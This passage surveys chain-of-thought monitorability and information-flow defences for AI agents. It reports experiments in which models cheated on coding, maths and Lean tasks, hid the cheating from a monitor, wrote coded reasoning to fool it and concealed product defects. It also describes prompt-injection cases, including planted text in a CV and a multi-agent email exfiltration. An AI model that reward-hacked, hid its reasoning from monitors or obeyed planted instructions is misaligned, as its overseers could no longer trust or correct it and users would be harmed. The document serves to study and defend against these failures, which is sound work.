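I(Y;Z|X) is the mutual information, in nats, between the attribute and the reasoning for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.005, then δ is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so reading the reasoning improves accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If it is zero, reading the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy.

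For each chain of thought, the proof compares the probabilities an ideal monitor would give to Y with and without reading it. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. Pinsker's inequality sets an upper limit on that difference based on the amount of information gained. Averaging over all chains gives the bound.

The bound is loose. Reasoning that turns a 50–50 guess into a 55–45 guess carries 0.005 nats, for which the bound allows a gain of ten points in accuracy. The actual gain is five points, which is the most that 0.005 nats can produce. The bound is too high because its proof counts both the rise in one answer's probability and the matching fall in the others'. From 0.5 nats upward the bound is useless, because it allows a gain of 100 points. For higher accuracies, Anwar and colleagues calculate the minimum information a monitor needs.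 If the attribute is present half the time, the reasoning must carry at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

Accuracy is a poor measure when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of its runs, and one chain of thought in ten contains a warning sign that raises the probability of cheating to 30%. The best guess is still "no cheating" every time, so δ is zero. But the runs with the warning sign contain 60% of the cheating, and a developer would want to identify them.

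### Information about the wrong part of the output

Reasoning can carry a lot of information about the output but none about the attribute. Suppose an engineering agent reports whether a design is stable, and either runs the full simulation or skips it. The two results are equally likely, and the agent skips the simulation half the time, whatever the result. Its reasoning always gives the result but never mentions the simulation.

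| Reasoning | Outputs that remain possible | Chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| "The design is stable." | Stable with simulation, or stable with shortcut | 50% |
| "The design is unstable." | Unstable with simulation, or unstable with shortcut | 50% |

Before reading, the monitor faces four equally likely outputs, or two bits of uncertainty. Afterwards two outputs remain, or one bit, so the reasoning carries one bit about the output. The chance of a shortcut is 50% before and after, so the reasoning carries nothing about the shortcut. Anwar and colleagues prove that the information about the output always splits in this way:

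```
I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)
  1 bit  =  0 bits  +   1 bit
```

The first term on the right is the information about the attribute, and the second is the information about everything else in the output. Neither can be negative, so if the reasoning carries no information about the output, it carries none about the attribute, and a monitor gains nothing by reading it. Information about the output is necessary for monitoring but, as the example shows, not sufficient.

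A model that needs its reasoning may still not be monitorable, as Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiments also suggested. Its I(O;Z|X) must be above zero, but all of that information may be about the result. I(O;Z|X) can also be above zero when the model doesn't need its reasoning, for example because the text explains an answer after the fact or repeats it.

Some attributes depend on details that the model settles only after it has finished reasoning. In one of Anwar and colleagues' examples, a chain of thought describes a correct recursive algorithm. Whether the program runs out of stack memory, however, depends on how the code passes a large matrix, so even an ideal reader of the reasoning could only estimate the odds of a crash.

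An ideal monitor that saw the prompt and output would not need the reasoning, because those two already determine Y. Yet Baker and colleagues' monitor caught far more cheating when it could read both the reasoning and the output. Anwar and colleagues explain that real monitors have limited abilities, and a plain statement of intent can be much easier for a monitor to use than code it would have to analyse.

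### Two errors of practical monitors

In this account, a practical monitor has to predict what the model will do after writing this reasoning, and then judge whether such an output has the attribute. Errors in the prediction create an information gap. Errors in the judgement create an elicitation error. Both are measured in nats, and the monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most:

```
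√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))
```

A model that reasons in a private code would cause a large information gap, because an outside reader couldn't tell what the text leads to. Elicitation error occurs when the monitor could predict the output but misjudges it, perhaps because the monitor believes a plausible excuse or follows a planted instruction. The judges that accepted faulty security analyses in Li and colleagues' test probably made this error, since the faults were plainly visible. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for now, because current models are not good at reasoning in a private code.

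Elicitation error and the information gap also have different remedies. A stronger monitor or a clearer definition of the attribute can reduce elicitation error. A monitor can reduce the information gap by learning from examples of the model's reasoning and outputs. In theory, using a copy of the model as the monitor removes the gap, because the copy predicts outputs exactly as the original does. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Stickland and Korbak in which a model trained to write coded reasoning was best at monitoring itself. However, the copy must still report what it finds, and its report may be unreliable if the model has a reason to hide something.

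The limit on δ ignores how hard the text is to read. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the original as an unencrypted copy, even though nobody without the key can use it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz et al., 2026) therefore measures usable information, which is how much a text improves a particular reader's performance on a task. It compares a reader who may know the code with an equally capable one who doesn't. If a chain of thought raises the first reader's accuracy by 30 points and the second's by 10, the "steganographic gap" is 20 points, and two thirds of the usable information is hidden from the second reader. This test can detect a code without deciphering it, but the auditor needs a second reader of similar ability who is known not to share the code.

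### Rewarding informative reasoning

Because I(Y;Z|X) depends on how the model writes, training can change it. A developer may not know which attribute will matter, so Anwar and colleagues reward information about the whole output, I(O;Z|X), which requires no labels. They sample 16 responses to each prompt and divide each output's probability given its own chain of thought by its average probability across all 16 chains. They base the reward on the logarithm of this ratio.

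Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.10, so the ratio is about 8 and the model earns a reward. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after every chain, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero, because the choice of chain made no difference.

They tested this in three settings where a model could score well by cheating:

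- short Python problems, where the model saw two tests and could store their answers in its code, while a third test stayed hidden
- hard maths problems, where the grader also accepted any negative number
- translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where the grader checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would pass

The models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. In some runs, they also earned a reward when a monitor, itself a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read their reasoning and found no cheating. The table gives results from the end of training. For comparison, the last row shows training that used correct labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict.

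| Reward | Python: cheating | Python: monitor accuracy | Maths: cheating | Maths: monitor accuracy | Lean: cheating | Lean: monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 96% | 92% | 99% | 32% | 85% | 16% |
| Task and monitor | 72% | 28% | 97% | 6% | 98% | 1% |
| Task, monitor and information | 12% | 89% | 1% | 94% | 26% | 51% |
| Task, monitor and correct labels | 5% | 94% | 1% | 94% | 6% | 81% |

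In maths and Lean, the reasoning came to hide the cheating even when the reward didn't depend on the monitor. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor made this worse in all three settings. In one Python example, the task was to remove nested records from a list of values. The reasoning described going through the list and dropping them, but the code just returned stored answers for the two visible tests. The monitor passed this reasoning, which could also have come before honest code.

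The information reward greatly reduced cheating. There is less evidence that it made the remaining cheating easier to detect, because the monitor's accuracy depends on how much cheating there is. With cheating at 12%, a monitor that always output "no cheating" would be right 88% of the time, almost the same as the 89% in the table. In the other two settings, this constant monitor would be more accurate than the real one, at 99% against 94% in maths and 74% against 51% in Lean.

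Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide better evidence on detection. They applied the information reward as a separate stage after other training, concentrated it on the least informative chains, and penalised changes in which outputs follow from a given chain. They started with a Python model that had learned to hide its cheating. After this training, the model cheated 27% of the time, down from 86%. A monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4% before the training, but still missed more than 60%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Training the model to write chains of about the same length without the information reward brought detection to 3.9%, so longer text doesn't explain the gain.

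Results were better for a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. After further training, it denied a defect in 25% of relevant cases, down from 56%, and the monitor detected 93% of its denials, up from 40%.

A model could game the information reward by copying its output into its reasoning. In the first paper's Lean runs, 53% of the chains contained the complete output, but removing the copied text barely changed the monitor's accuracy. The researchers also told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, about the reward and how to exploit it. That model copied answers more often, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of its responses.

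Private codes are a more serious problem, because the reward measures how much information the model itself can recover from the text. Anwar and colleagues show this with simple equations such as 32*u + 4 = 3044. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for solving the equation while making the monitor predict a wrong answer. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning, fooled the monitor almost every time and solved about 60% of the equations. They then added the information reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor and reasoned openly. In three, it partly fooled the monitor, sometimes by writing mistakes that it ignored in its final answer. In the fifth, it wrote heavily coded reasoning, which received the highest information score but made it much worse at solving the equations. A more capable model might be able to reason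 in code and still solve them. Anwar and colleagues suggest measuring the information with a different model, such as the monitor, so that a code that model couldn't read would earn no reward.

Their estimates also can't establish that a particular model's reasoning is uninformative, because the estimator gives only a lower bound on the information. Showing that a monitor could gain no more than some amount would require an upper bound.

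### What the agent did and which input caused it

The main difficulty in auditing hidden influence is the assumption that the prompt and output determine Y. This assumption holds for "Did the code cheat?", which someone can answer by checking the code, but not for "Did the forum remark change this order?", because the same prompt and the same order from B are compatible with either answer.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads the remark and orders from B 60% of the time. Just before each order, it writes either "B has a good delivery record, so B" or "A is cheaper, so A". The reasoning predicts the supplier perfectly, so it carries 0.97 bits of information about the order, the maximum possible given the uncertainty in the choice. But the remark's influence is completely hidden, because the reasoning never mentions it.

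The formula holds the whole prompt fixed, including the remark, so it can't measure what changes when the remark is absent. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether their account covers properties of the model's computation, as opposed to its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* comes closer to the question with an experiment in which a model made ethical judgements after reading a cue that favoured answer B. After training with the information reward, the model chose B about as often as before. The share of reasoning chains with a passage that measurably shifted the answer rose from 24% to 32%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The reasoning may have come to affect the answer more, but the experiment did not measure whether the reasoning named the cue as a factor.

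### Measuring flow in bits

Quantitative information flow, a method from security research, applies this mathematics to a source that can vary. It measures how many bits pass from an input to an output, whereas ordinary taint tracking records only whether any could. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes that noninterference is the special case in which the flow is zero. *Quantitative information flow as network flow capacity* (McCamant and Ernst, 2008) presents a tool that works on large programs. It observes a program's runs and gives an upper limit, such as "17 bits", on what they reveal, including through implicit flows. GIF, from Štorek and colleagues, estimates information flow in bits for language models.

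Most of this work concerns leaked secrets, but Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define a matching measure for untrusted input, which they call contamination:

```
contamination = I(untrusted input ; trusted output | trusted input)
```

Here only the trusted input is held fixed, which in the toner example means the user's request and everything on the forum page except the remark. If the remark is present half the time, the earlier order rates (60% with it and 45% without) give a contamination of about 0.016 bits per order. Even such a small flow can be harmful, since supplier B gets 15 more orders in every hundred when the remark is present.

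Averages in bits can also mislead because, as Geoffrey Smith points out, mutual information can fail to limit the chance of guessing a secret in one try. For example, one program might reveal the first 8 bits of a 64-bit password in every run, and another all 64 bits in one run out of eight. Both leak 8 bits on average, but only the second gives an attacker a one-in-eight chance of learning the whole password from a single run. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) describes Smith's alternative, min-entropy leakage, which is based on how much an output improves the chance of a correct guess. A planted remark that usually has no effect on an agent but occasionally controls it completely would raise the same problem.

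Contamination leaves out the chain of thought, but the same formula could measure how much the reasoning reveals about whether the remark was present. The reasoning might reveal something even if it never mentions the remark, because an input can leave other traces. In Macar and colleagues' hinted chains, for example, the word "Wait" appears less often. An auditor with thousands of chains from both conditions could learn to recognise such differences, but a monitor reading a single chain would have only weak evidence.

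## Which influences should count as violations?

Even if an auditor could measure exactly how much the forum remark contributed to an order from B, they would still have to decide whether it was allowed to contribute. The user's request is supposed to influence the order, and so are the delivery times on the forum page, because the agent opened the page to find them.

Štorek and colleagues measure influence in a hiring case much like David C's. An employer tells an agent to recommend only candidates with at least five years of relevant experience, but the agent obeys an instruction planted in an unqualified applicant's CV. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the planted instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A high number alone doesn't establish a violation, since an honest CV listing ten years of experience should also have a strong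 influence. Štorek and colleagues therefore use a separate policy to determine violations, under which untrusted input must not control a privileged hiring recommendation.

### Exceptions to a flow policy

A flow policy states which kinds of data may influence which outputs. The simplest one for the toner agent would forbid untrusted text from influencing an order, but then the agent couldn't use the delivery times. Confidentiality policies have the same problem. A password checker has to reveal something about the password, because even a failed login shows that the guess was wrong. Designers therefore add exceptions called declassification, which releases secret data, and endorsement, which accepts untrusted data.

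Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for releasing secrets by what a system may release, who may release it, where in the system and when. They suggest that the same four dimensions apply to endorsement. Here is how they might apply to the toner agent:

| Dimension | Releasing a secret | Accepting the forum page |
|---|---|---|
| What | At most four digits of a credit card number | The delivery times, but not opinions about suppliers |
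| Who | Only the owner of the data | The user, but not the author of the page |
| Where | Only one designated part of the program | Only a component that extracts delivery times |
| When | A software key, once the buyer has paid | Only after checking a supplier's digital signature |

A policy that covers one dimension can leave a gap in another. If a policy lets each purchase reveal four digits of a card number but doesn't specify who picks the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. For integrity, Sabelfeld and Sands suggest "robust endorsement": untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. By this standard, the toner agent can't endorse the forum page after reading it, because the page may have influenced that decision.

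Sabelfeld and Sands also considered a "why" dimension but left it out, because the reason for an exception depends on the application and designers should settle it before anyone writes the code.

### How three steps make a label useless

To enforce any of these rules, a system needs labels that distinguish one action from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem, because the "or" rule still gives a model's output every label in its context. Suppose the toner agent looks up prices in the company catalogue, reads the forum and places an order:

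| Step | Tool call | Label on the call | Label on the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_prices()` | user | user, catalogue |
| 2 | `read_forum()` | user, catalogue | user, catalogue, forum |
| 3 | `place_order(...)` | user, catalogue, forum | user, catalogue, forum |

The label on the third call is the same whether the agent orders from A on price, orders from B because of the remark, or sends the money to an account number planted on the page. A policy based on the forum label must therefore block the call in all three cases or allow it in all three. Every later call also has this label, including a harmless message telling the user that the toner is on its way.

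The label can persist after the run ends. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, combines the labels of everything a command reads into one label. It also stores labels with files, so a later command that reads a file inherits its label. If the toner agent saves its notes to a file, next month's order may also carry the forum label.

### FIDES: keeping untrusted text out of the planner's sight

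*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design that avoids much of this over-tainting. Each piece of data carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. At a model call, integrity labels combine by the same "or" rule, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result.

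FIDES keeps untrusted tool results from reaching the planner, the model that plans the actions. It stores each result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the system fills in the content when the call runs. If a user asks to forward three emails to a colleague, the planner can arrange this without reading them. If a task requires reading the text, such as summarising it, the planner can send the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner may also open a variable itself, but this makes the planner's context untrusted.

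The policy check before each tool call requires consequential actions, such as payments, to come from a trusted context. The policy can set a different rule for each argument. For example, it can require the choice of a message's recipient to come from a trusted context but allow the body to come from a web search.

When a decision depends on what the untrusted text contains, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as whether any of the emails requests a meeting. FIDES records the type of the answer in its label, and a policy may then endorse a yes-or-no answer because it carries at most one bit. Costa and colleagues argue that a single Boolean is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent reads. That seems right for an instruction to email private files to a stranger. But the choice between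 suppliers A and B also takes only one bit, so this exception could allow the forum remark to influence it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without the restricted answers, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded once the policy checks were on, with or without hidden variables. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

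| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Policy checks, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The second row shows that over-tainting reduces task completion in three of the four settings. Travel is an exception because many of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context. Hiding the data recovers part of the loss, but FIDES still completes only about 50% of tasks on average across the settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68% of the travel tasks.

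In many of the banking failures, the system was working as intended. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the file makes the context untrusted, so the system blocks the payment. The user wants the file to influence the payment in those tasks, but the policy cannot record that permission.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes a later system, Prudentia, which adds a way for the agent to ask the user to endorse untrusted data before reading it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The paper also argues that the earlier comparison was unfair to FIDES, because in practice an unprotected agent would need human approval for every consequential action. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent under that rule completed 24% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone,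 compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for Prudentia. No real users took part. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would grant it, so the results don't show how often users would endorse something they shouldn't.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), also separates planning from reading. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes the whole plan as a Python program before any untrusted data arrives. A quarantined model processes the untrusted data, and the software that runs the program tracks which values depend on which sources and checks them at each tool call. For the toner order, the plan might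 look like this in simplified form:

```
page   := read_forum()
sooner := quarantined_model("Who delivers sooner, A or B?", page)
if sooner = "B" then place_order("B") else place_order("A")
```

The forum page cannot add a step to this program, such as sending an email to an outsider. But untrusted data may affect which planned branch runs. If the remark leads the quarantined model to answer "B" when A delivers sooner, the agent orders from B while still following its plan. CaMeL can also enforce policies on the data that goes into a tool call, but someone has to write a policy that covers this case.

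The page affects the order through the `if`, so this is an implicit flow in Denning and Denning's sense. FIDES's formal guarantee covers only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect bar an agent that had read secret data from using any tool with publicly visible effects. *SPA* (2026) uses a stricter checker that gives every action inside a branch the label of the condition, so both orders in the program above would count as untrusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also tracks control flow, to guarantee a probabilistic form of noninterference, and warns that ignoring control flow weakens the guarantee most where data and control are interchangeable.

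Stricter tracking catches the remark, but it also blocks the legitimate use of delivery times. A designer could permit that use by endorsing only the two delivery times, as numbers of days, and having the program compare them. The remark could then not directly affect the comparison, but it could still cause the quarantined model to misreport a number. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FIDES, where a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary.

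*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that this kind of protection reduces task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, a figure it gives for FIDES and CaMeL together. With GPT-4o, FIDES reduced completion by more than that in the banking and Slack tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. They built a system of three CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. This in effect endorsed the text, though nobody had decided to endorse it, because the notification agent treated the whole request as coming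 from its user. It then sent the email.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest of the five models they tested.

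### Dropping labels that were not needed

FIDES and CaMeL limit over-tainting by controlling what the planner reads. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, let the model read everything and then look for labels that the output doesn't need. Their method, permissive propagation, has four steps:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
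2. The system removes the documents with the most restrictive labels and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes.
3. If the change is below a chosen tolerance, the model answers again without those documents.
4. The system returns only the new answer, with the less restrictive label.

Siddiqui and colleagues measure the change in perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric average of the token probabilities. If the toner agent's answer were the single token "B", with a probability of 0.60 with the forum page and 0.45 without it, removing the page would raise the perplexity from 1.67 to 2.22. That rise exceeds the tolerance of 0.2 in their agent experiment, so the order would keep the untrusted label. But a tool call usually has many tokens, most of them predictable. If "B" is one of ten tokens and the other nine are certain, the perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.08, and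 the system drops the label.

The trusted label is correct, even though the remark has the same effect on the original choice in both cases. The system runs the agent again without the forum page and sends the new order instead of the original, so the order it sends can't depend on the remark. This holds even when the estimate of influence is wrong or an attacker has manipulated it. But removing the page also removes the delivery times, so the new order may be worse.

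Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which didn't need the untrusted document. It found the better label in 17 of those 20 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and in 19 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they asked the models which documents had influenced the answer, the smaller model found 9 and the larger one 16. On a harder task with 14 documents and about 16,000 possible labels, the method found the exact label 86% of the time, compared with 2% and 13% when the models reported their own influences. These models are old, and self-reports improved with size, so the gap may be smaller today.

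Permissive propagation and Sightline both prune labels, but permissive propagation can't help when the task needs the untrusted page. An attacker can also add distracting text that makes the trusted documents seem insufficient on their own, which keeps the restrictive label in place and limits what the agent can do. But a trusted source can endorse an untrusted one by repeating it. If the office manager also writes that everyone uses B, the agent can reach the same order without the forum, so the order becomes trusted.

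### Does stating an influence make it acceptable?

Whether an agent's reasoning states an influence is a separate question from whether the policy permits it. If an agent writes that it is sending money because a website told it to, it has stated the influence completely, but the payment is still a violation. The toner agent might send the cartridges to the address in the user's profile without mentioning the profile, and nobody would object to that influence.

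An agent can also state the true cause of its choice without giving a good reason for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced an action from the evidence that supports it, and notes that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If a salesperson for B wrote the forum remark, the explanation "everyone here uses B, so B" may accurately describe how the agent chose, but it is a poor reason for the purchase.

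Articulating the influence does let users review it. A user who reads that sentence can ask who wrote the remark, cancel the order or tell the agent to ignore such remarks in future. The sentence supplies the "why" that Sabelfeld and Sands left out of their dimensions, and a label that lists the forum as a source can't supply it. But this only helps if someone reads the explanation in time, and a user who receives hundreds of approval requests may stop reading them carefully.

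It would be risky to let the agent's explanation also grant the permission. An explanation written after the agent has read untrusted text may be a product of that text, which is the problem that robust endorsement is meant to prevent. Prudentia instructs the agent to justify opening an untrusted variable and to list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards. The justification helps the agent avoid opening variables unnecessarily, but it doesn't change any label. The context becomes untrusted unless the user endorses the data, however good the justification is. *APPA* (2026) similarly limits automatic classifiers, which can label data from an unlabelled source only up to a ceiling that someone has set in advance.

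A policy can, however, require disclosure. The user might tell the toner agent that it may use other people's preferences to settle a close call if it says so. If the remark then led the agent to choose B, the order would comply if the agent wrote "the prices are close, so I chose the supplier more people use", but would be a violation if the agent gave only B's delivery record as its reason.

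## Can flow be measured inside the model?

To enforce a disclosure rule like this one, an auditor needs evidence that the remark influenced the order even when the reasoning mentions only B's delivery record. Running the agent many times with and without the remark can provide it, but takes hundreds of runs for each input, and an agent may read thousands of sentences before it acts. Two tools from 2026, GIF and Sightline, estimate influence from the model's internal computation on a single recorded run. GIF calculates how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Sightline records which parts of the prompt the model drew on as it produced the output.

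### How GIF measures flow

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Its layers turn the embeddings into a hidden state, another list of numbers, and a final step turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The scores then become probabilities. Unlike a word, which can only be replaced by another word, an embedding can change by any amount, however small.

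Štorek and colleagues use this to define flow. They take a span of the prompt, such as the forum remark, and imagine adding a small random nudge *U* to its embeddings while everything else in the prompt stays fixed. The flow from the span is the mutual information between *U* and the next token *Y*, or how much someone who sees the token learns about the nudge. Calculating this exactly would mean averaging the model's output over every possible nudge, so GIF uses an approximation with three parts:

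- The Jacobian, *J*, is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the hidden state changes as one number in the span's embeddings changes. A small nudge *u* therefore moves the hidden state by about *Ju*.
- The matrix *W* converts the movement of the hidden state into changes in the token scores.
- The Fisher factor, *F*^½, weights the score changes by how much they alter the probabilities. A slightly higher score for a token with almost no chance makes hardly any difference.

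Multiplying the three gives a matrix *A* = *F*^½*WJ*. GIF then replaces the model with a Gaussian channel, a standard object in information theory whose output is *AU* plus random noise of a fixed size. The information that such a channel carries has an exact formula:

```
flow = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)
     = ½ [log(1 + τλ₁) + log(1 + τλ₂) + ...]
```

Here *I* is the identity matrix and τ is the variance of the nudges. Each λ measures how strongly nudges in one direction affect the output, and directions that don't affect it add nothing. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits.

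For the toner order, suppose A and B are the only possible next tokens, only one direction matters, and a typical nudge to the remark moves the gap between the two tokens' scores by one unit. If *p* is the probability of B, the formula reduces to ½ log₂(1 + *p*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.6, the flow is about 0.16 bits.

The figures in the hiring example (82 bits from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's criteria and 16 from the rest) are estimates of this kind. Larger nudges would raise all three, so comparing them is more informative than looking at any one figure. GIF measures how visible small changes to the remark's embeddings would be in the output, whereas the contamination measure concerns whether the remark was present at all and so can never exceed one bit.

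### What "locally sound" covers

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is "locally sound", meaning that the true flow from a nudge is at most the formula's value plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as the nudges get smaller. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly near the recorded prompt, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

The guarantee applies to one prompt, one span, one output token and very small changes. It doesn't cover deleting the remark or changing it to "everyone here uses A", because those changes are large and the slopes at the starting point may predict their effects poorly. An auditor who asks whether the remark changed the order is asking about a large change like these.

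The practical version of GIF also approximates the sum of the λ values, using a few random probes, because calculating the full Jacobian for a single output token would take thousands of backward passes through the model (2,880 for GPT-OSS-120B). On 150 output tokens, a single probe ranked the inputs in nearly the same order as the exact calculation (correlation 0.957), but the sizes of the scores were often well off. Eight probes removed most of that error. The guarantee still holds with high probability with enough probes, but the main experiments depend only on the ranking.

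### Finding planted text in agents' records

Štorek and colleagues tested GIF on records from six open-weight models on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB plant malicious instructions in what an agent reads, and AgentDAM checks whether a browsing agent discloses private information. For each action, GIF ranked the tokens in the agent's context by their flow into it. The researchers then counted how many of the top 50 belonged to the planted instruction or the private information. A useful measure should give higher counts in runs where the agent misbehaved.

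The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 91% | 92% | 75% |
| Simple gradient | 90% | 92% | 74% |
| RTBAS, an attention-based tool | 84% | 76% | 57% |

The simple gradient measures only how the score of the token the model wrote changes with each input. It does almost as well as GIF, so the information theory seems to add little when ranking inputs.

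This test relies on the benchmarks' labels for the planted text, which a real auditor wouldn't have. In a second test, a language model judged each action after seeing the user's task and the one to three spans that GIF ranked highest. Across the detection measures, its scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those of the same model reading the whole record. On AgentDojo and MSB, it used 59% to 73% fewer tokens.

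In one AgentDojo record, the benchmark's check missed an influence on the agent. A planted message told the agent to send the contents of one person's email to another address. The agent wrote to that address but sent details of a calendar event instead, so the benchmark counted the attack as a failure. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the recipient's address to the planted message.

### Attention as the route between tokens

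Sightline is based on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the only step in a layer that moves information between positions.

Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head gives that position and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then takes a weighted average of their contents. Xu and colleagues call the weight that later positions give to an input the "reading" of that input. If no later position reads the forum remark at all, a small change to the remark can't affect the order. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that attention is an important route. It examined how information about a role in the prompt reaches a model's output, and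 found that intervening on attention had a larger effect than intervening on the layers' position-by-position processing.

Xu and colleagues turn this into a "routing bound". For a single head, it says:

```
effect at position t of a small change at position s  ≤  a × c
```

Here *a* is the attention weight that *t* gives to *s*, and *c* depends on the head's other numbers. A change at *s* can alter the content the head collects or how much attention *s* receives. Both effects are proportional to *a* to first order, so a head that gives *s* no weight passes on neither.

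Information can also travel in several steps. If a word in the middle of the prompt gives the remark a weight of 0.2, and the order gives that word a weight of 0.1, this route contributes at most 0.02 times the constants for each step. The full bound adds up the contributions of all such routes, much like a taint label that weakens with every transfer. In Qwen3-8B, the direct route from input to output carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input. Sightline records only this direct route.

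Some newer models replace part of their attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. An input can make such a layer discard earlier content even if no later position reads that input. Xu and colleagues compare this to an implicit flow, and the routing bound doesn't cover it.

### Inputs that a model reads but does not use

A small attention weight limits the size of an input's effect, but a large weight doesn't guarantee any effect. A head can give the remark a lot of weight and pass on nothing from it, or a second head can cancel what the first one adds. In one of the paper's examples, the model reads both a user's query and a delimiter (a marker that separates parts of the text), but only the query affects its answer. Low attention doesn't rule out influence either, because even a small effect can decide the answer.

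Sightline therefore learns from examples when attention to an input indicates that the model used it. For each attention head, it records the average and highest weights on the input, and the input's share of the head's attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so each input gets 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression combines them into one score, in which attention from some heads counts against use. The query in the example scores +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7. Averaging the heads within each layer made the results clearly worse.

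The examples came from prompts in open-source programs, and three language models labelled them using the procedure from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*.

### Setting a limit on missed flows

Sightline removes the taint label from any input that scores below a threshold. Xu and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a decision rule makes a chosen type of error. Suppose an auditor has labelled examples from 999 families of code repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. The auditor picks one true flow at random from each family, sorts the 999 scores and uses the tenth lowest as the threshold. If a new family resembles the old ones, the score of a true flow picked at random from it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has at most a 10 in 1,000, or 1%, chance of falling below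 the threshold.

The researchers grouped examples by family because the flows in one program tend to be missed together. The 1% is an average over programs, so the chance of missing a particular remark could be higher. The 1% also holds only if new programs are similar to the old ones, which they wouldn't be if someone wrote text to escape detection.

They tested Sightline on 2,103 repository families that it hadn't seen in training. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so a tracker that labels everything would have labelled those wrongly. With the threshold set for 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of true flows and removed this share of the unnecessary labels:

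| Model | Sightline | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% |

Nemotron has only 4 attention layers out of 42, and half of its layers are state-space layers, which may explain its lower figure.

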